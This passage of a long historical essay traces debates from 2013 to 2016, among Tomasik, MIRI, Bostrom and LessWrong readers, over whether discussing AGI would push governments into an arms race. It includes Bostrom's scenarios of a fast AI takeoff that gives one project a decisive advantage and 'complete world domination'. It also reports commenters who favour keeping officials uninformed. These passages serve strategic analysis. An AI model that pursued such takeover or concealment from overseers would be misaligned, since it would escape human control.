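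Tomasik took the objection seriously and reminded readers of the unilateralist's curse. He suggested that if open discussion turned out to be too dangerous, people could promote international cooperation "without explaining why", since there were plenty of other reasons for it. Advocates would still work on the problem in public and would hide only their main motive.

### How dangerous open discussion would be

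Tomasik last revised the essay in February 2016. In that version, he says his gut feeling is that talking about arms races is "not too risky". One of his reasons is that nobody can contain the basic idea, because governments and even moviegoers already know about super-powerful AI. This is a reason not to try to keep AGI secret, but it doesn't address the worry about an attention hazard.

Tomasik's argument about timing is better. He argues that governments that think about the problem decades before AGI is feasible can see that there is time to negotiate, and that a country that delays gives up little because most AI research is public. Governments that discover the problem at the last minute are more likely to panic and build up their own defenses. Tomasik and his friend agree that a warning makes governments act sooner, but the friend expects them to spend the extra time building, while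 Tomasik expects them to spend at least some of it negotiating.

Tomasik's evidence for this was thin. He quoted the arms control scholar Ted Greenwood, who wrote in 1986 that no agreement had ever stopped the United States from making a technological change it wanted and was able to make while the agreement lasted. If that pattern holds for AGI, early negotiations might produce treaties that limit only technologies that no country much wants. Tomasik also noted that countries had successfully banned biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers.

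Secrecy also hinders regulation, because governments cannot design inspections or restrict a technology without knowing what it is. Tomasik thought that describing an arms race made a more persuasive case for global governance than a general appeal for harmony. That counts against his own fallback of promoting cooperation without giving the reason. A donor or diplomat who hears only the general appeal has no grounds to prefer measures that would help with AGI, such as verifying what happens inside computer laboratories, over other work for peace.

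Tomasik also gave evidence on how many people feared that discussing AGI would start an arms race. He observed that most analysts of military arms races do not worry much about discussing them, and said he had "never heard criticism against people who talk too much about arms races", apart from the one comment from his friend. He acknowledged a weakness in this evidence, which is that people who think a subject is too dangerous to discuss in public will not say so in public. Still, he moved in the circles where the fear is supposed to have been widespread, and he had heard it privately from only one person.

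He concluded that a wrong decision either way would probably not be disastrous, because all the material was already public somewhere. The possible gains and losses from discussing it seemed to him roughly equal.

### The replies on LessWrong

One reader asked whether Tomasik had "really just publicly" posted an idea when a major open question was whether to discuss it publicly. Another replied that posting on LessWrong is not the same as campaigning to bring the idea to governments' attention. Tomasik answered that he had discussed whether to publish in two private conversations beforehand, and that the general view was that sharing the essay on LessWrong would do more good than harm. He added that it was not obvious that telling governments would be bad on balance, but that "we should get careful consensus" before doing so, though he did not say who would have to agree.

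Bostrom and colleagues recommend, roughly, consulting other people first. Under the independent errors assumed earlier, a writer and two others would all approve a harmful post (value −1) with probability 0.16³, or about 0.4 percent of the time, and a beneficial one (value +1) about 60 percent of the time. Consulting two people is therefore a strong safeguard against publishing a harmful post, provided all three judge independently.

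Some readers wanted governments to stay ignorant. One wrote that most governments were still noticing the internet, and that probably nobody had the job of noticing the risk from unfriendly AI. The reader added that if governments seemed to be overlooking AGI until it was too late for them to build it first, "we should probably encourage it". This reader openly recommended keeping officials uninformed but did not mention a race. The comment was part of a list of ways someone other than a government might build the first AGI, so the motive was closer to the seizure claim.

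The reply was that government development might be better than a "Wild West of private groups". If only the United States and China were racing, they would have some chance of agreeing on a treaty, and each could reward or punish the other's behavior over repeated interactions. Many unregulated private developers would find it much harder to cooperate. Tomasik makes the same point in the essay and adds that governments that recognized the problem could forbid private development, although the news might also make private developers hurry.

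In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, whether two governments are safer than a dozen companies depends on the level of enmity within each group. With *μ* = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, two governments with the maximum enmity of 1 face a 50 percent chance of disaster. A dozen companies face the same chance if their enmity is only one-sixth, and a higher chance if it is greater. A reader who thinks companies see one another as ordinary business rivals could therefore accept the model and still prefer the companies. Someone in the discussion gave another reason to prefer them, saying that governments have "some really scary terminal values", meaning goals they pursue for their own sake.

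Another reader felt uneasy about discussing AI research at all and wrote, "One can't warn of the dangers of AI, without bragging of their power." This reader could not tell whether a warning would make unfriendly AI more or less likely, and decided to warn only people who already showed an interest. That rule avoids drawing new people to the subject, but it would also leave out most officials until they became interested for some other reason, and by then they might already have a program.

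Participants also disagreed about whether governments could build AGI. One mentioned the American government's recent trouble with simple websites. Others pointed to its record with the internet, code-breaking and nuclear weapons. If the skeptics were right, a government that believed the claims about AGI would still be a weak competitor, though it could take over a strong company. One participant noted that the discussion assumed governments would recognize AGI as a security threat, "which is not a given". Another replied that whether anyone should want them to recognize it was an interesting question, and leaned toward yes because it is generally better for governments to understand catastrophic risks.

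Miller's speeches provoked the sharpest exchange. One reader objected to planning nuclear wars decades in advance and proposed an international treaty enforced by the threat of conventional war. The same reader predicted that LessWrong would reject the idea because people there preferred deception and secrecy and wanted to "Be Part of the Conspiracy". Another reader raised a concern about embarrassment, which can also keep people quiet. This reader thought Miller's scenarios were useful as a warning but bad for public relations, since it was hard enough to get anyone to take the risk from AI seriously without adding apocalyptic fantasies.

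### Officials who do too little

While Tomasik's readers debated whether governments would overreact, MIRI was mainly studying whether they would react well enough. It had no policy of avoiding the subject in print. In July 2013 it published a technical report, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy 2013), which Sotala announced as the first comprehensive survey of the field. The report sorted proposals into what societies could do, how people could constrain an AGI from outside, and how programmers could build one that is safe by design. The proposals for society ranged from regulating research to giving up the technology. Sotala and Yampolskiy later published the survey, free to read, in the physics journal *Physica Scripta* (2015).

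In a LessWrong post the same year, *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, asked whether leaders could manage without the kind of special efforts that Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted. He set out an argument for hope, with a basic structure that came from Shulman, that AI would probably give visible signs before it became dangerous, and that leaders would see them and take precautions because their own lives were at stake. Climate change is different because the people who decide about it can expect others to suffer most of the damage.

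This argument assumes that attention from the powerful makes AGI safer. Muehlhauser did not endorse it, but his doubts were not about a race. He thought that AGI had at least a 10 percent chance of arriving without visible signs, that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and that their safety measures would probably be insufficient. In a follow-up, *Elites and AI*, he gave his answer at the time as "probably not" and collected other people's opinions, including Yudkowsky's, which was even more pessimistic. Some of his readers talked about getting jobs in government, which suggests they did not want to keep officials from hearing about AGI.

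One reader thought competition made a leader's incentives just as bad for AGI as for climate change, because being careful can mean not being the first to publish. Muehlhauser's optimist can reply that the damage from AGI would reach the leader personally, but a leader's caution protects him only if other leaders are careful too.

MIRI also asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to examine how policy-makers had handled comparable problems, and promised in advance to publish the whole email exchange. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) summarizes the first results. Muehlhauser and Sinick chose six features of the invention of AGI that a useful historical case should share. Two cases came out as follows:

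| Feature of the AGI problem | 2008 financial crisis | Eradication of smallpox |
|---|---|---|
| The threat comes at a somewhat unpredictable time | Yes, though financial crises recur | No, the disease was thousands of years old |
| The world has little experience with it | Partly; it was new in degree, not in kind | Partly; some countries had already eliminated it |
| It needs difficult global coordination | Difficult coordination, but mostly within one country | Yes, but of a different sort |
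| It needs much careful work in advance | Sinick could not tell | Yes, but mostly done before the campaign began |
| Policy-makers have strong personal incentives to solve it | Partly, to protect their reputations | Countries could save the cost of vaccination |
| Failure is a global disaster | Smaller than AGI, but closer than the other cases | Yes, with about 2 million deaths a year by 1966 |

MIRI set aside climate change because its harm falls mainly on poor countries, and geomagnetic storms because their damage is too small. Even the highest estimate for the storms was $1.5 trillion over fifty years, while the financial crisis cost Americans about $13 trillion.

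Sinick concluded that the financial crisis gave a small but significant reason to doubt that policy-makers would deal with AI successfully. The crisis hurt a broad range of people, many of them powerful, and they still failed to prevent it. Key officials were overconfident and ignored the regulator Brooksley Born when she warned about excessive borrowing. No single agency was responsible for other risks, so each could leave them to somebody else. Sinick drew all this from one book by Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, and MIRI called the findings tentative.

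Born's experience is some evidence against the claim that talk of AGI would start an arms race, because the officials who heard her did nothing. But she was asking them to restrain a profitable business, whereas someone who describes AGI to a defense ministry is also describing a weapon. Officials might ignore a request for restraint but act on news of a weapon. Sinick's cases don't show whether they would. Nuclear proliferation, the obvious case of states competing for a weapon, was on the list for later study. He looked briefly at the Cuban missile crisis and found many poor decisions by leaders who had strong personal reasons to avoid a nuclear war. He thought even a 1 percent chance of such a war would count as evidence against leaders handling AI well.

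### Von Neumann's ultimatum

In *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs* (2014), the pseudonymous writer Gwern retold the start of the nuclear arms race as a story that appears to be about future AI. A country called Nacirema develops a powerful technology and uses it abroad too early, killing hundreds of thousands of people. Experts expect a hostile country in the East to need at least ten years to copy it. A famous scientist proposes that Nacirema threaten to destroy the rival unless it accepts inspections to prove that it is not developing the technology. The politicians do nothing, the rival copies the technology in half the expected time, and an arms race begins. At the end Gwern reveals that the technology is nuclear fission, the countries are the United States and the Soviet Union, and the scientist is the mathematician John von Neumann.

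The parable is a reply to people who expect politicians to act sensibly once the danger is plain. Officials in 1945 had seen the weapon work, heard from scientists they respected and had several years to decide. Gwern thought that if politicians would not act decisively then, they never would. The story also weakens the case for trying to prevent a race by saying nothing, because the weapon's use had made its power obvious to everyone, and American scientists could not have talked the Soviet government into ignoring it.

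Many readers thought the politicians had been right. One wrote that von Neumann's plan would have required inspectors in every research institution in the world, including those of allies, and a willingness to destroy anyone who resisted, for as long as nuclear weapons remained a threat. Gwern replied that controlling a few materials and specialists would have been enough, since bombs need uranium ore and enrichment takes conspicuous equipment. Shulman and Armstrong had noted that inspectors would have much less to look for with AI. Another reader thought Stalin might have treated the ultimatum as a bluff, forcing the United States to either back down or start a war.

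Gwern also warned against judging the decision by the fact that humanity survived the Cold War, since nobody would be alive to criticize the decision otherwise. The critic accepted this but maintained the narrower claim that rejecting this particular plan was right even if the Cold War was very dangerous. If so, the case reveals less about the incompetence of elites than Gwern supposed, because refusing to start a war is sometimes the better choice, even though it looks the same as inertia in the record.

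### Why MIRI turned to technical work

At the start of 2013 MIRI shifted its main effort from strategy, the study of how AGI might arrive and what to do about it, to the mathematics of friendly AI. An organization afraid of attracting governments to AGI might well make that change. The best evidence of MIRI's reasons is a conversation held on October 27, 2013, which MIRI (2014) published the following January as a 62-page transcript. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser spoke for MIRI. The other participants were Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science; and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist at Stanford and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.

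Muehlhauser gave several reasons for the change. He said that nobody else was going to make technical progress on friendly AI, and he expected that some strategic questions could be answered only by trying to build such a system. He also said that technical problems attracted stronger thinkers and got more response from universities, and that FHI and other groups had taken over strategy research and community building. Yudkowsky said more simply that civilization did not seem to be handling the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it".

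Fear of a race between states was not among the reasons for the decision. Nobody in the transcript mentions such a race or proposes keeping AGI from the attention of governments. MIRI edited the text partly to protect private content, so the participants may have discussed more than they published. But Muehlhauser's stated reasons are enough to explain the decision. He still cared about strategy, and was recruiting mathematicians at the time to read a draft of Bostrom's book on the subject.

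MIRI's reason for secrecy concerned technical results. Muehlhauser said that somebody would use knowledge about friendly AI to build AGI, so it might be unsafe to do most of the work in public. Yudkowsky agreed. He estimated that specifying the right goals was only a tenth of the problem, and that the rest was building the AI itself to an unusually rigorous standard. Results about how to build the AI would help any careless developer. This worry applied to many possible readers besides governments, and would remain even if every government had promised not to race.

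Late in the conversation, Karnofsky argued for bringing in many more academics. Yudkowsky could not see how everyone could learn to build a friendly AI without somebody building an unfriendly one five years earlier. Karnofsky replied that people had sometimes recognized a technology as dangerous and agreed to hold back until everyone was ready, and that in many of those cases the government took control of the technology. In 2008, Shulman had described such takeovers as a danger for a private firm to avoid, but Karnofsky offered them as grounds for hope. He suggested studying how other dangerous technologies had developed, and expected that recognition of the danger would bring seriousness and cooperation.

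Yudkowsky brought up the physicist Leo Szilard, who had struggled to get people to take nuclear chain reactions seriously until Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt. Yudkowsky thought a president today would pay no attention. Karnofsky and Amodei disagreed. Karnofsky said it was not very hard to win powerful supporters for caution once people heard that a technology had military implications. Amodei believed that DARPA, the American defense research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns, and said its officials had been more worried than he thought justified.

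Szilard's 1939 letter warned Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and it helped start the American program that built one. Of the historical cases mentioned in these years, it is the closest match to the claim that talk of AGI would start a government arms race, because scientists who feared a weapon told their government about it and the government then made the weapon. Yudkowsky used the case only as an example of officials who listened, and nobody drew the lesson that such a warning could help start a weapons program.

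Yudkowsky said that if people whom politicians recognized as leaders in AI made a fuss about needing AI to fight terrorism, they might get a $100 million project. He was less sure that anyone could explain friendly AI to politicians. He ranked dangers by how easy they are to understand, from asteroids through global warming, engineered viruses and nanotechnology to friendly AI, and thought governments could follow only as far as the viruses. On this account, an official can understand that AI is useful against an enemy but not that it might endanger its owner. The claim that talk of AGI would start an arms race requires a listener who understands only that much. When Yudkowsky considered trying to win powerful people's support for caution, he concluded that he was "not sure that could be done at all, let alone productive".

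## 2014–2015: Governments in Bostrom's Superintelligence

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014), which MIRI had been asking mathematicians to read in draft, was mostly about how to control a machine far more intelligent than people. Bostrom gave governments only a few pages, mainly in chapter 5, on who might build such a machine first, and chapter 14, on whether competitors could cooperate. But the book reached far more readers than the papers by Shulman and Armstrong had, and some readers drew conclusions from it that Bostrom had not.

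### A lead large enough to dominate

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources sufficient for "complete world domination". Whether one project gets such a lead depends on how far ahead of the others it is and how long AI takes to rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it, which he calls the takeoff. If the takeoff lasts days and the second project is months behind, the first will finish before the second begins. If the takeoff lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together.

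Bostrom estimated the likely gap by comparing when the United States and the Soviet Union acquired six technologies. The slower country was about 49 months behind with the fission bomb, 36 with the fusion bomb and 60 with missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. The gap was only one to four months for satellites, human spaceflight and intercontinental missiles. All these gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

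A takeoff of medium length could still produce a single winner. In Bostrom's example, the takeoff lasts a year and the second project is six months behind. Progress is fairly slow for the first nine months, while people still do most of the work. The AI then starts to contribute more to its own improvement than people do, and the takeoff is complete three months later. When the leader finishes, its rival is three months away from the point where progress speeds up.

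The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to take over the world, partly because of the harm a war would have done. Bostrom thought a large enough technological lead could let a country take over without that harm. He imagined a country that could disarm all the others by pressing a button, without hurting anyone. Even a state with no wish to dominate others would have to worry about a rival that could do this.

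The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disputed that such a lead was likely. Katja Grace (2014) included his dissent in *Superintelligence 7*, one of her weekly posts for an online reading group on the book. Like Hanson, he argued that new technologies usually spread. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

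In the comments, Christiano added that if a firm became economically dominant, governments or others would probably confiscate its assets by force before it began seizing theirs. Someone who doubts that AI will give anyone a decisive advantage can therefore still accept the seizure claim, since a valuable industry is worth taking over anyway. But if no one gains a decisive advantage, a country that comes second loses much less and has less reason to take risks to come first.

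### Whether governments would see it coming

Bostrom expected governments to "seek to nationalize any project on their territory" that they thought was close to a takeoff. A powerful state might also obtain foreign projects through espionage, theft, kidnapping, bribery or conquest, and might destroy any it could not obtain. If global institutions were strong enough by then, they might put promising projects under international control instead.

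Bostrom wrote that intelligence agencies did not appear to be looking very hard for promising AI projects, presumably because hardly anyone thought superintelligence was near. He added in an endnote that they might be looking hard without showing it. He thought the major agencies would probably start monitoring relevant researchers once prestigious scientists commonly believed there was a substantial chance that superintelligence was "just around the corner". Any project that made enough progress could then be "promptly nationalized". Political elites might also regulate or outlaw civilian work in sensitive areas if they were persuaded that the risk was serious.

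The passage allows for both seizure and restraint, and both depend on scientific opinion. Governments would take over laboratories only if scientists believed that superintelligence was near. They would restrict civilian work only if politicians also believed that superintelligence was dangerous, which they would probably learn from scientists too. Bostrom does not say which response is more likely or better. He also does not describe one country reacting to another here, so the passage supports the seizure claim but not the ignition claim.

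He also leaves open what would change scientists' minds. An alarming book might, but so might progress in the laboratory, which silence about the risks would not prevent. In chapter 4, he writes that if a promising project's achievements are public, interest in machine intelligence may grow as "various powers scramble to get in on the game". Visible results also set off the scramble in James Miller's account of brain emulations.

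Bostrom thought tracking the leading project would be much easier than stopping everyone. An AI researcher needs only a personal computer, and can do some of the work with pen and paper. But an agency could identify most of the capable people with a long-standing interest in AGI from their degrees, papers, conference talks and forum posts. Many people who discussed AGI on LessWrong would have been easy to find this way.

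One participant in Grace's reading group concluded that if governments can nationalize the few most successful projects more easily than they can find and ban every small one, an alarmed government will tend to start its own program and try to stay ahead of the small ones. The participant called this "a pro-arms-race dynamic". It gives the ignition claim a mechanism it often lacks by explaining why even a government that would prefer a ban might end up racing. The argument is weaker if AGI turns out to need a large industrial effort, since a ban would then have to cover only a few organizations. Bostrom left open whether AGI would need such an effort.

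He also gave many reasons why governments might not see superintelligence coming. Some breakthroughs are hard to forecast, and bureaucracies can be slow to understand a development that is clear to outsiders. The subject could become taboo because of a religious or political controversy, or because people associate it with a discredited figure. Companies might lobby to protect profitable businesses. Academics might unite against colleagues who express concern. In an endnote, he observed that researchers may welcome a little public alarm while it makes their work seem important, then stop welcoming it when they begin to fear funding cuts and regulation. He attributed this worry about premature regulation to AI researchers and did not present it as his own.

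Even if the agencies got it right, political leaders might not act. Bostrom's example was the letter from Szilard and Einstein. Yudkowsky had mentioned it a year earlier as a case of officials who listened, but Bostrom used it to show how much effort it took to make them listen. Szilard persuaded the physicist Eugene Wigner to get Einstein to sign a letter urging Roosevelt to look into atomic bombs. Even when the project had reached its full scale, Roosevelt and his successor, Harry Truman, doubted that the bomb would work or matter much.

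If leaders are that hard to convince, a few essays about AGI are unlikely to start a weapons program. But despite Roosevelt's doubts, the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, so a government may only need to think that a weapon is possible and that an enemy may be building it. Bostrom noted that the war and the fear of a German bomb motivated many of the scientists, and that many governments might struggle to mount such an intensive and secret effort in peacetime.

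In a short blog post from June 2023, *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, Carrigan called the passage on monitoring politically naive. He objected above all to the assumption that technology firms "aren't already bound up in the national security infrastructure". If firms are already involved, agencies can learn about AI progress from companies they work with, without waiting for prestigious scientists to change their minds. They may also see no need to nationalize a company that already cooperates. People worried about AGI would then keep very little from the government by being discreet.

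Carrigan gives no examples, and his criticism applies better to large companies than to the lone programmers and small teams that Bostrom also had in mind. Bostrom partly anticipates the objection in an endnote about agencies that look in secret. Still, he describes governments as outsiders who must first discover what AI developers are doing, which was doubtful even in 2014 for the largest companies.

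### Planning for oblivious governments

*Superintelligence* comes closest to recommending silence in a passage about when a small group can have the most influence. Bostrom wrote that once states take an active part, a few activists will probably find it harder to affect the outcome, "for better or worse". In his view, private individuals can do the most to reduce the risk if the big players remain "relatively oblivious", or if activists' early efforts strongly affect when states get involved and with what attitude. He concluded that activists may want to plan mostly for these cases, even if they think it more likely that states will end up in charge.

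This is advice about which future to prepare for, and it does not imply that activists should try to keep states oblivious. Suppose a group thinks there is an 80 percent chance that states will take charge. Its work would lower the risk of catastrophe by only 0.1 percentage points if they do, but by 2 points if they remain oblivious. Preparing for the first case would lower the risk by 0.08 points on average and preparing for the second would lower it by 0.4, so the group should prepare for the second. But suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is 30 percent if states remain oblivious and 20 percent if they take charge. Keeping them oblivious would then raise the risk by ten points so that the group could lower it by two.

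Grace noticed this gap. She pointed out that activists could also try to change how likely the large players are to pay attention, if they thought this attention would make the outcome much better or much worse. She did not say which effect it would have. Someone would want less attention from governments if they expected them to race, and more if they expected them to regulate sensibly.

### The case for working together

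Bostrom gave his version of the racing claim in chapter 14. He wrote that a race dynamic exists when one project fears that another will overtake it, even if the other project isn't real. His example was the Allies, who would probably have built the atomic bomb more slowly if they had not mistakenly believed that Germany might be close. He expected at least a mild race to superintelligence, and possibly a severe one. He also summarized the model he had developed with Armstrong and Shulman.

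If two powerful states are racing, the one behind may attack in desperation, and the leader may attack first because it expects this. A race between companies or universities would involve much less violence, but Bostrom thought its overall consequences might be "almost as bad", because most of the expected harm comes from neglecting safety. If he was right and companies would have raced anyway, a warning that brings in governments makes things only somewhat worse, mainly by adding the danger of war. The warning does much more harm if the companies would otherwise have been slow and careful.

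Bostrom thought collaboration would reduce haste, leave more room for safety work, prevent violent conflict and let projects share ideas about how to control an AI. It would probably also spread the benefits more widely, which he considered fair because everyone shares the risk. He thought sharing them was also in people's self-interest, because the universe may contain more than one empty galaxy for every person alive, and most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies.

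But an international project would be hard to set up. Countries worked together on the International Space Station and the Large Hadron Collider mainly to share costs, and neither project had great military importance. A joint superintelligence project might have to isolate its scientists from the rest of the world except for a single monitored communication channel. Bostrom thought this level of security nearly unattainable at the time. A software developer in the reading group also doubted the idea, arguing that small teams whose members know one another well write the best software. The developer suggested having one team write the code while outside teams study it for flaws.

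Mistrust is a further obstacle. At the Reykjavík summit in 1986, Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile defense technology with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, because the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows.

Bostrom's most important case of failed cooperation is the Baruch Plan, which he discusses in chapter 5 as a peaceful way for a country to use a decisive lead. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. Under the plan, a United Nations agency would control nuclear technology and the mining of uranium and thorium. The permanent members of the Security Council would give up their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that a great power that broke the agreement could not block its own punishment. Stalin saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies, and he rejected the plan.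 An arms race followed, as many people had predicted.

Both governments knew how powerful the bomb was, but that was not enough to produce an agreement. The timing was also bad, because one side already had the bomb and the other was being asked to give up its chance of getting one. Bostrom does not make the connection, but the plan fits his later argument for starting early. In chapter 14, he argues that countries and companies will find it easiest to agree to share the benefits while nobody knows who will win. The leader has less reason to join as the race nears its end.

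However, Bostrom also thought it would be hard to set up a formal worldwide collaboration until many more people recognized the prospect of superintelligence than did in 2014. In chapter 5, he wrote that countries might be more likely to coordinate if they appreciated the importance of an intelligence explosion well in advance. These are arguments against keeping governments ignorant. If he was right, silence might delay the start of a race, but it would also delay the agreement that could prevent one, perhaps until the leader no longer wanted it.

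For the time being, Bostrom proposed a moral norm that required no treaty and would not speed up AI research. Under this "common good principle", people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. A company could apply the principle by promising to distribute any annual profits above, say, a trillion dollars evenly among everyone on Earth. States could agree to do the same if one country's output exceeded, say, 90 percent of the world's. Such promises cost almost nothing to make because hardly anyone expects profits or output to reach those levels.

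Responsible individuals and organizations would adopt the principle first, and governments could write it into laws and treaties later. A participant in the reading group thought everyone would support the principle until they were ahead, then refuse to share. Bostrom conceded that "pious words" would not make a dangerous technology safe, but hoped that people who made the commitment might gradually come to mean it.

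### What Bostrom advised about publicity

Bostrom does not advise against publicity or tell readers to keep governments uninformed, either in his discussion of strategy in chapter 14 or in his recommendations in chapter 15. When he recommends secrecy, his concern, like MIRI's, is technical results that would also help people build an AI.

Bostrom warned that a public message can have effects its sender didn't intend. People will ignore it, misunderstand it or use it for their own purposes, and it will "bounce around like a pinball". This warning introduces a discussion of what he calls second-guessing, which means trying to get a better response from people by exploiting their biases than by presenting the case honestly. It isn't an argument for saying nothing to governments. His main example of second-guessing is an argument for starting research on a dangerous technology early, so that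 society will take the danger seriously in time.

Hiding AGI's importance from officials because they would react badly is a similar tactic, but it relies on their ignorance instead of their alarm. Bostrom thought there might be a moral case against second-guessing, because second-guessing makes it harder for people to learn what others really think and to trust one another.

Bostrom did not urge readers to approach governments either, and he did not say whether they should brief a defense ministry. He recommended more strategic analysis, a network of thoughtful donors and researchers, technical work on safety, and good practices among AI developers.

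### "The best possible position"

In November 2014, a week after the discussion of decisive strategic advantage, a member of the reading group proposed talks on an international treaty like those for nuclear weapons, cluster bombs and land mines. Another replied that any large country would see superintelligence as a way to win. The obvious move, this member argued, would be to call for a worldwide ban while secretly funding a program that would need only some computers and a group of researchers in a basement. The member added that the United States had refused to give up land mines, which are almost worthless by comparison.

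This member thought there was a significant chance that large states did not take superintelligence seriously, and wrote that this "might be the best possible position for them to take". The member thought "a full-blown armsrace" was likely if states began to appreciate its power without fully appreciating how hard it is to make it friendly, and judged that this danger outweighed the expected benefit of trying to ban superintelligence by treaty.

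That is the ignition claim. The member added that a race might follow even if officials appreciated the difficulty, because the choice is hard for a country that cannot coordinate with its rivals. Bostrom had supplied most of the premises, including how much the winner would gain, how easily a project could be hidden, and governments' lack of interest at the time. The member added the conclusion that governments should perhaps stay uninterested.

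The member who had proposed a treaty found the argument frightening but drew the opposite lesson. This member thought the United States, China and Russia must already have noticed what superintelligence could do and were probably already in a secret race, so treaty talks should start at once. Neither member gave evidence about what governments believed. A third participant thought people had neglected policy responses. In this participant's view, people could not just call a treaty hard but had to compare it with the alternative of building some safe kind of AI before anyone else built a powerful one.

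The discussion shows that people in the community were stating the ignition claim openly by late 2014. It does not show how common the view was, since only a few people took part and they disagreed. In *Superintelligence 28*, a March 2015 post for the same group, Miles Brundage argued, similarly to McGinnis, that corporate competition and national security research had already put AI in an arms race. If he was right, the question mattered less than either side supposed.

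### Publicity aimed at researchers

The risk from AI became widely known while the reading group debated whether states should know about it. The entrepreneur Elon Musk and the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates recommended Bostrom's book, and both publicly expressed alarm, as did the physicist Stephen Hawking. In October 2014 Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon and called for some regulation. Musk, whose companies did business with governments, was addressing them as well as the public, but his message was about regulating AI, not competing for it.

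The organized effort that followed was aimed mainly at researchers. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and others. It then published an open letter whose signatories called for more research on making AI reliable and beneficial. Brundage (2015) reported in *Taking superintelligence seriously* that Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research, including $1.5 million for a center led by Bostrom. Brundage also noted that Bostrom's ideas had gained influence at major technology companies, and that Bostrom's book contained few concrete proposals for acting on its concerns.

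The organizers' decision to address researchers is poor evidence that they wanted to avoid governments. Researchers were the people who could do the safety work, and many of them still considered the subject foolish. The organizers also involved famous businessmen and released an open letter, which they probably would not have done if they had feared that any public discussion of AGI would start an arms race.

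AI developers who disliked the publicity seem to have worried more about regulation. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, Goertzel (2015), a leading researcher who was trying to build AGI, took Bostrom to be arguing for heavy regulation of advanced AI, and perhaps for allowing only a small set of government-approved researchers to work on it. His reading fits Bostrom's warning that people would distort messages about AI, since it is stronger than what Bostrom wrote about governments, which was mostly a prediction of what they might do.

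Bostrom expected intelligence agencies to take notice if prestigious scientists came to think superintelligence was imminent, so by his account, addressing scientists was also an indirect way of reaching governments. But someone could sign the open letter without believing that superintelligence was imminent. Brundage, defending the book against its critics, wrote that highly intelligent AI might be decades away, but that safety work should start anyway because it would be so difficult. An intelligence officer who read this would have learned that respectable people were worried about AI, but not that there was any hurry to build it.

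## 2016–2017: Open Philanthropy on the dangers of attracting attention

The publicity around *Superintelligence* also reached the people who would soon fund much of the work on AI risk. Karnofsky, who was running Open Philanthropy by 2016, had known MIRI's arguments since 2007 and had published a long critique of the organization in 2012. He had assumed that if hardly any computer scientists endorsed the arguments, experts somewhere must have good replies to them. Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had given up his earlier view of AI risk, and he told the full story in Open Philanthropy's longer *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

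Karnofsky had skimmed Bostrom's book before it came out and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, public figures praised it, the computer scientist Stuart Russell agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem, and Karnofsky found the criticisms weak. After the Puerto Rico conference, he no longer believed that good replies existed. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI.

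Publicity had therefore done some good, at least with this donor. But when Karnofsky made the case for spending money on AI risk, he gave publicity as his first example of how well-meaning people could do harm.

### The decision to fund the work

In May 2016, Karnofsky explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* why his senior staff would spend more time on the subject that year than on any other. Open Philanthropy chose important causes that other funders neglected and where money could make a difference. Karnofsky considered this one important mostly because he estimated at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within twenty years. He held that estimate with what he called moderate robustness, and an estimate of at least 1 percent with high robustness. He thought twenty years was an urgent deadline for a philanthropist because new fields of research take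 so long to grow.

Before publishing, his staff asked 35 AI researchers they did not know well to discuss the plan, and 25 had done so by the time he wrote. About three-quarters of those 25 were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. The staff looked for skeptics and found fewer strong ones than they had expected. Most of the researchers seemed broadly supportive but had not spent much time on the question. The conversations probably overstate support in the field, since a few prominent people whom the staff suspected of being highly skeptical declined to talk.

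### From media coverage to bad laws

Karnofsky thought that efforts to draw attention to AI risk could lead to crude or inaccurate media stories, and to some degree already had. Such stories could prompt premature or counterproductive regulation. He thought the AI systems of 2016 posed few risks and did a lot of good, so rules that slowed them down would do real harm. Rules could also drive research underground or abroad, where presumably fewer people would be watching it.

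Publicity could do harm even if no law passed. Many AI researchers opposed regulation, and they might turn hostile to the whole subject of AI risk if they came to think that talking about it led to regulation. This would have been a serious setback, because Karnofsky wanted leading AI researchers to do much of the safety work.

He gave no example of a law that had arisen this way, or of a research group that had moved to escape one. His evidence for the first step was his impression of the press coverage. The 25 conversations are weak evidence against the last step, since most of these researchers were still willing to discuss the matter after two years of headlines about killer machines.

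In this account, officials respond to the danger of AI by trying to restrain it, whereas in the ignition claim they respond to its power by trying to get it first. Regulation slows research and a race speeds it up, but a person could fear both, since the same warning might frighten a legislature in one country and tempt a defense ministry in another. Karnofsky described only the frightened legislature. His remark about research moving abroad came closest to describing rivalry between countries, but it concerned researchers avoiding rules, not foreign governments wanting their work.

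He also expected that when transformative AI was very close, many people would be "intensely aware" of its benefits and risks. If he was right, governments would eventually notice anyway, and a warning in 2016 could only have made them notice sooner, perhaps by a decade or two. That could have meant a longer race, but also more time to prepare.

### Racing as a cause of accidents

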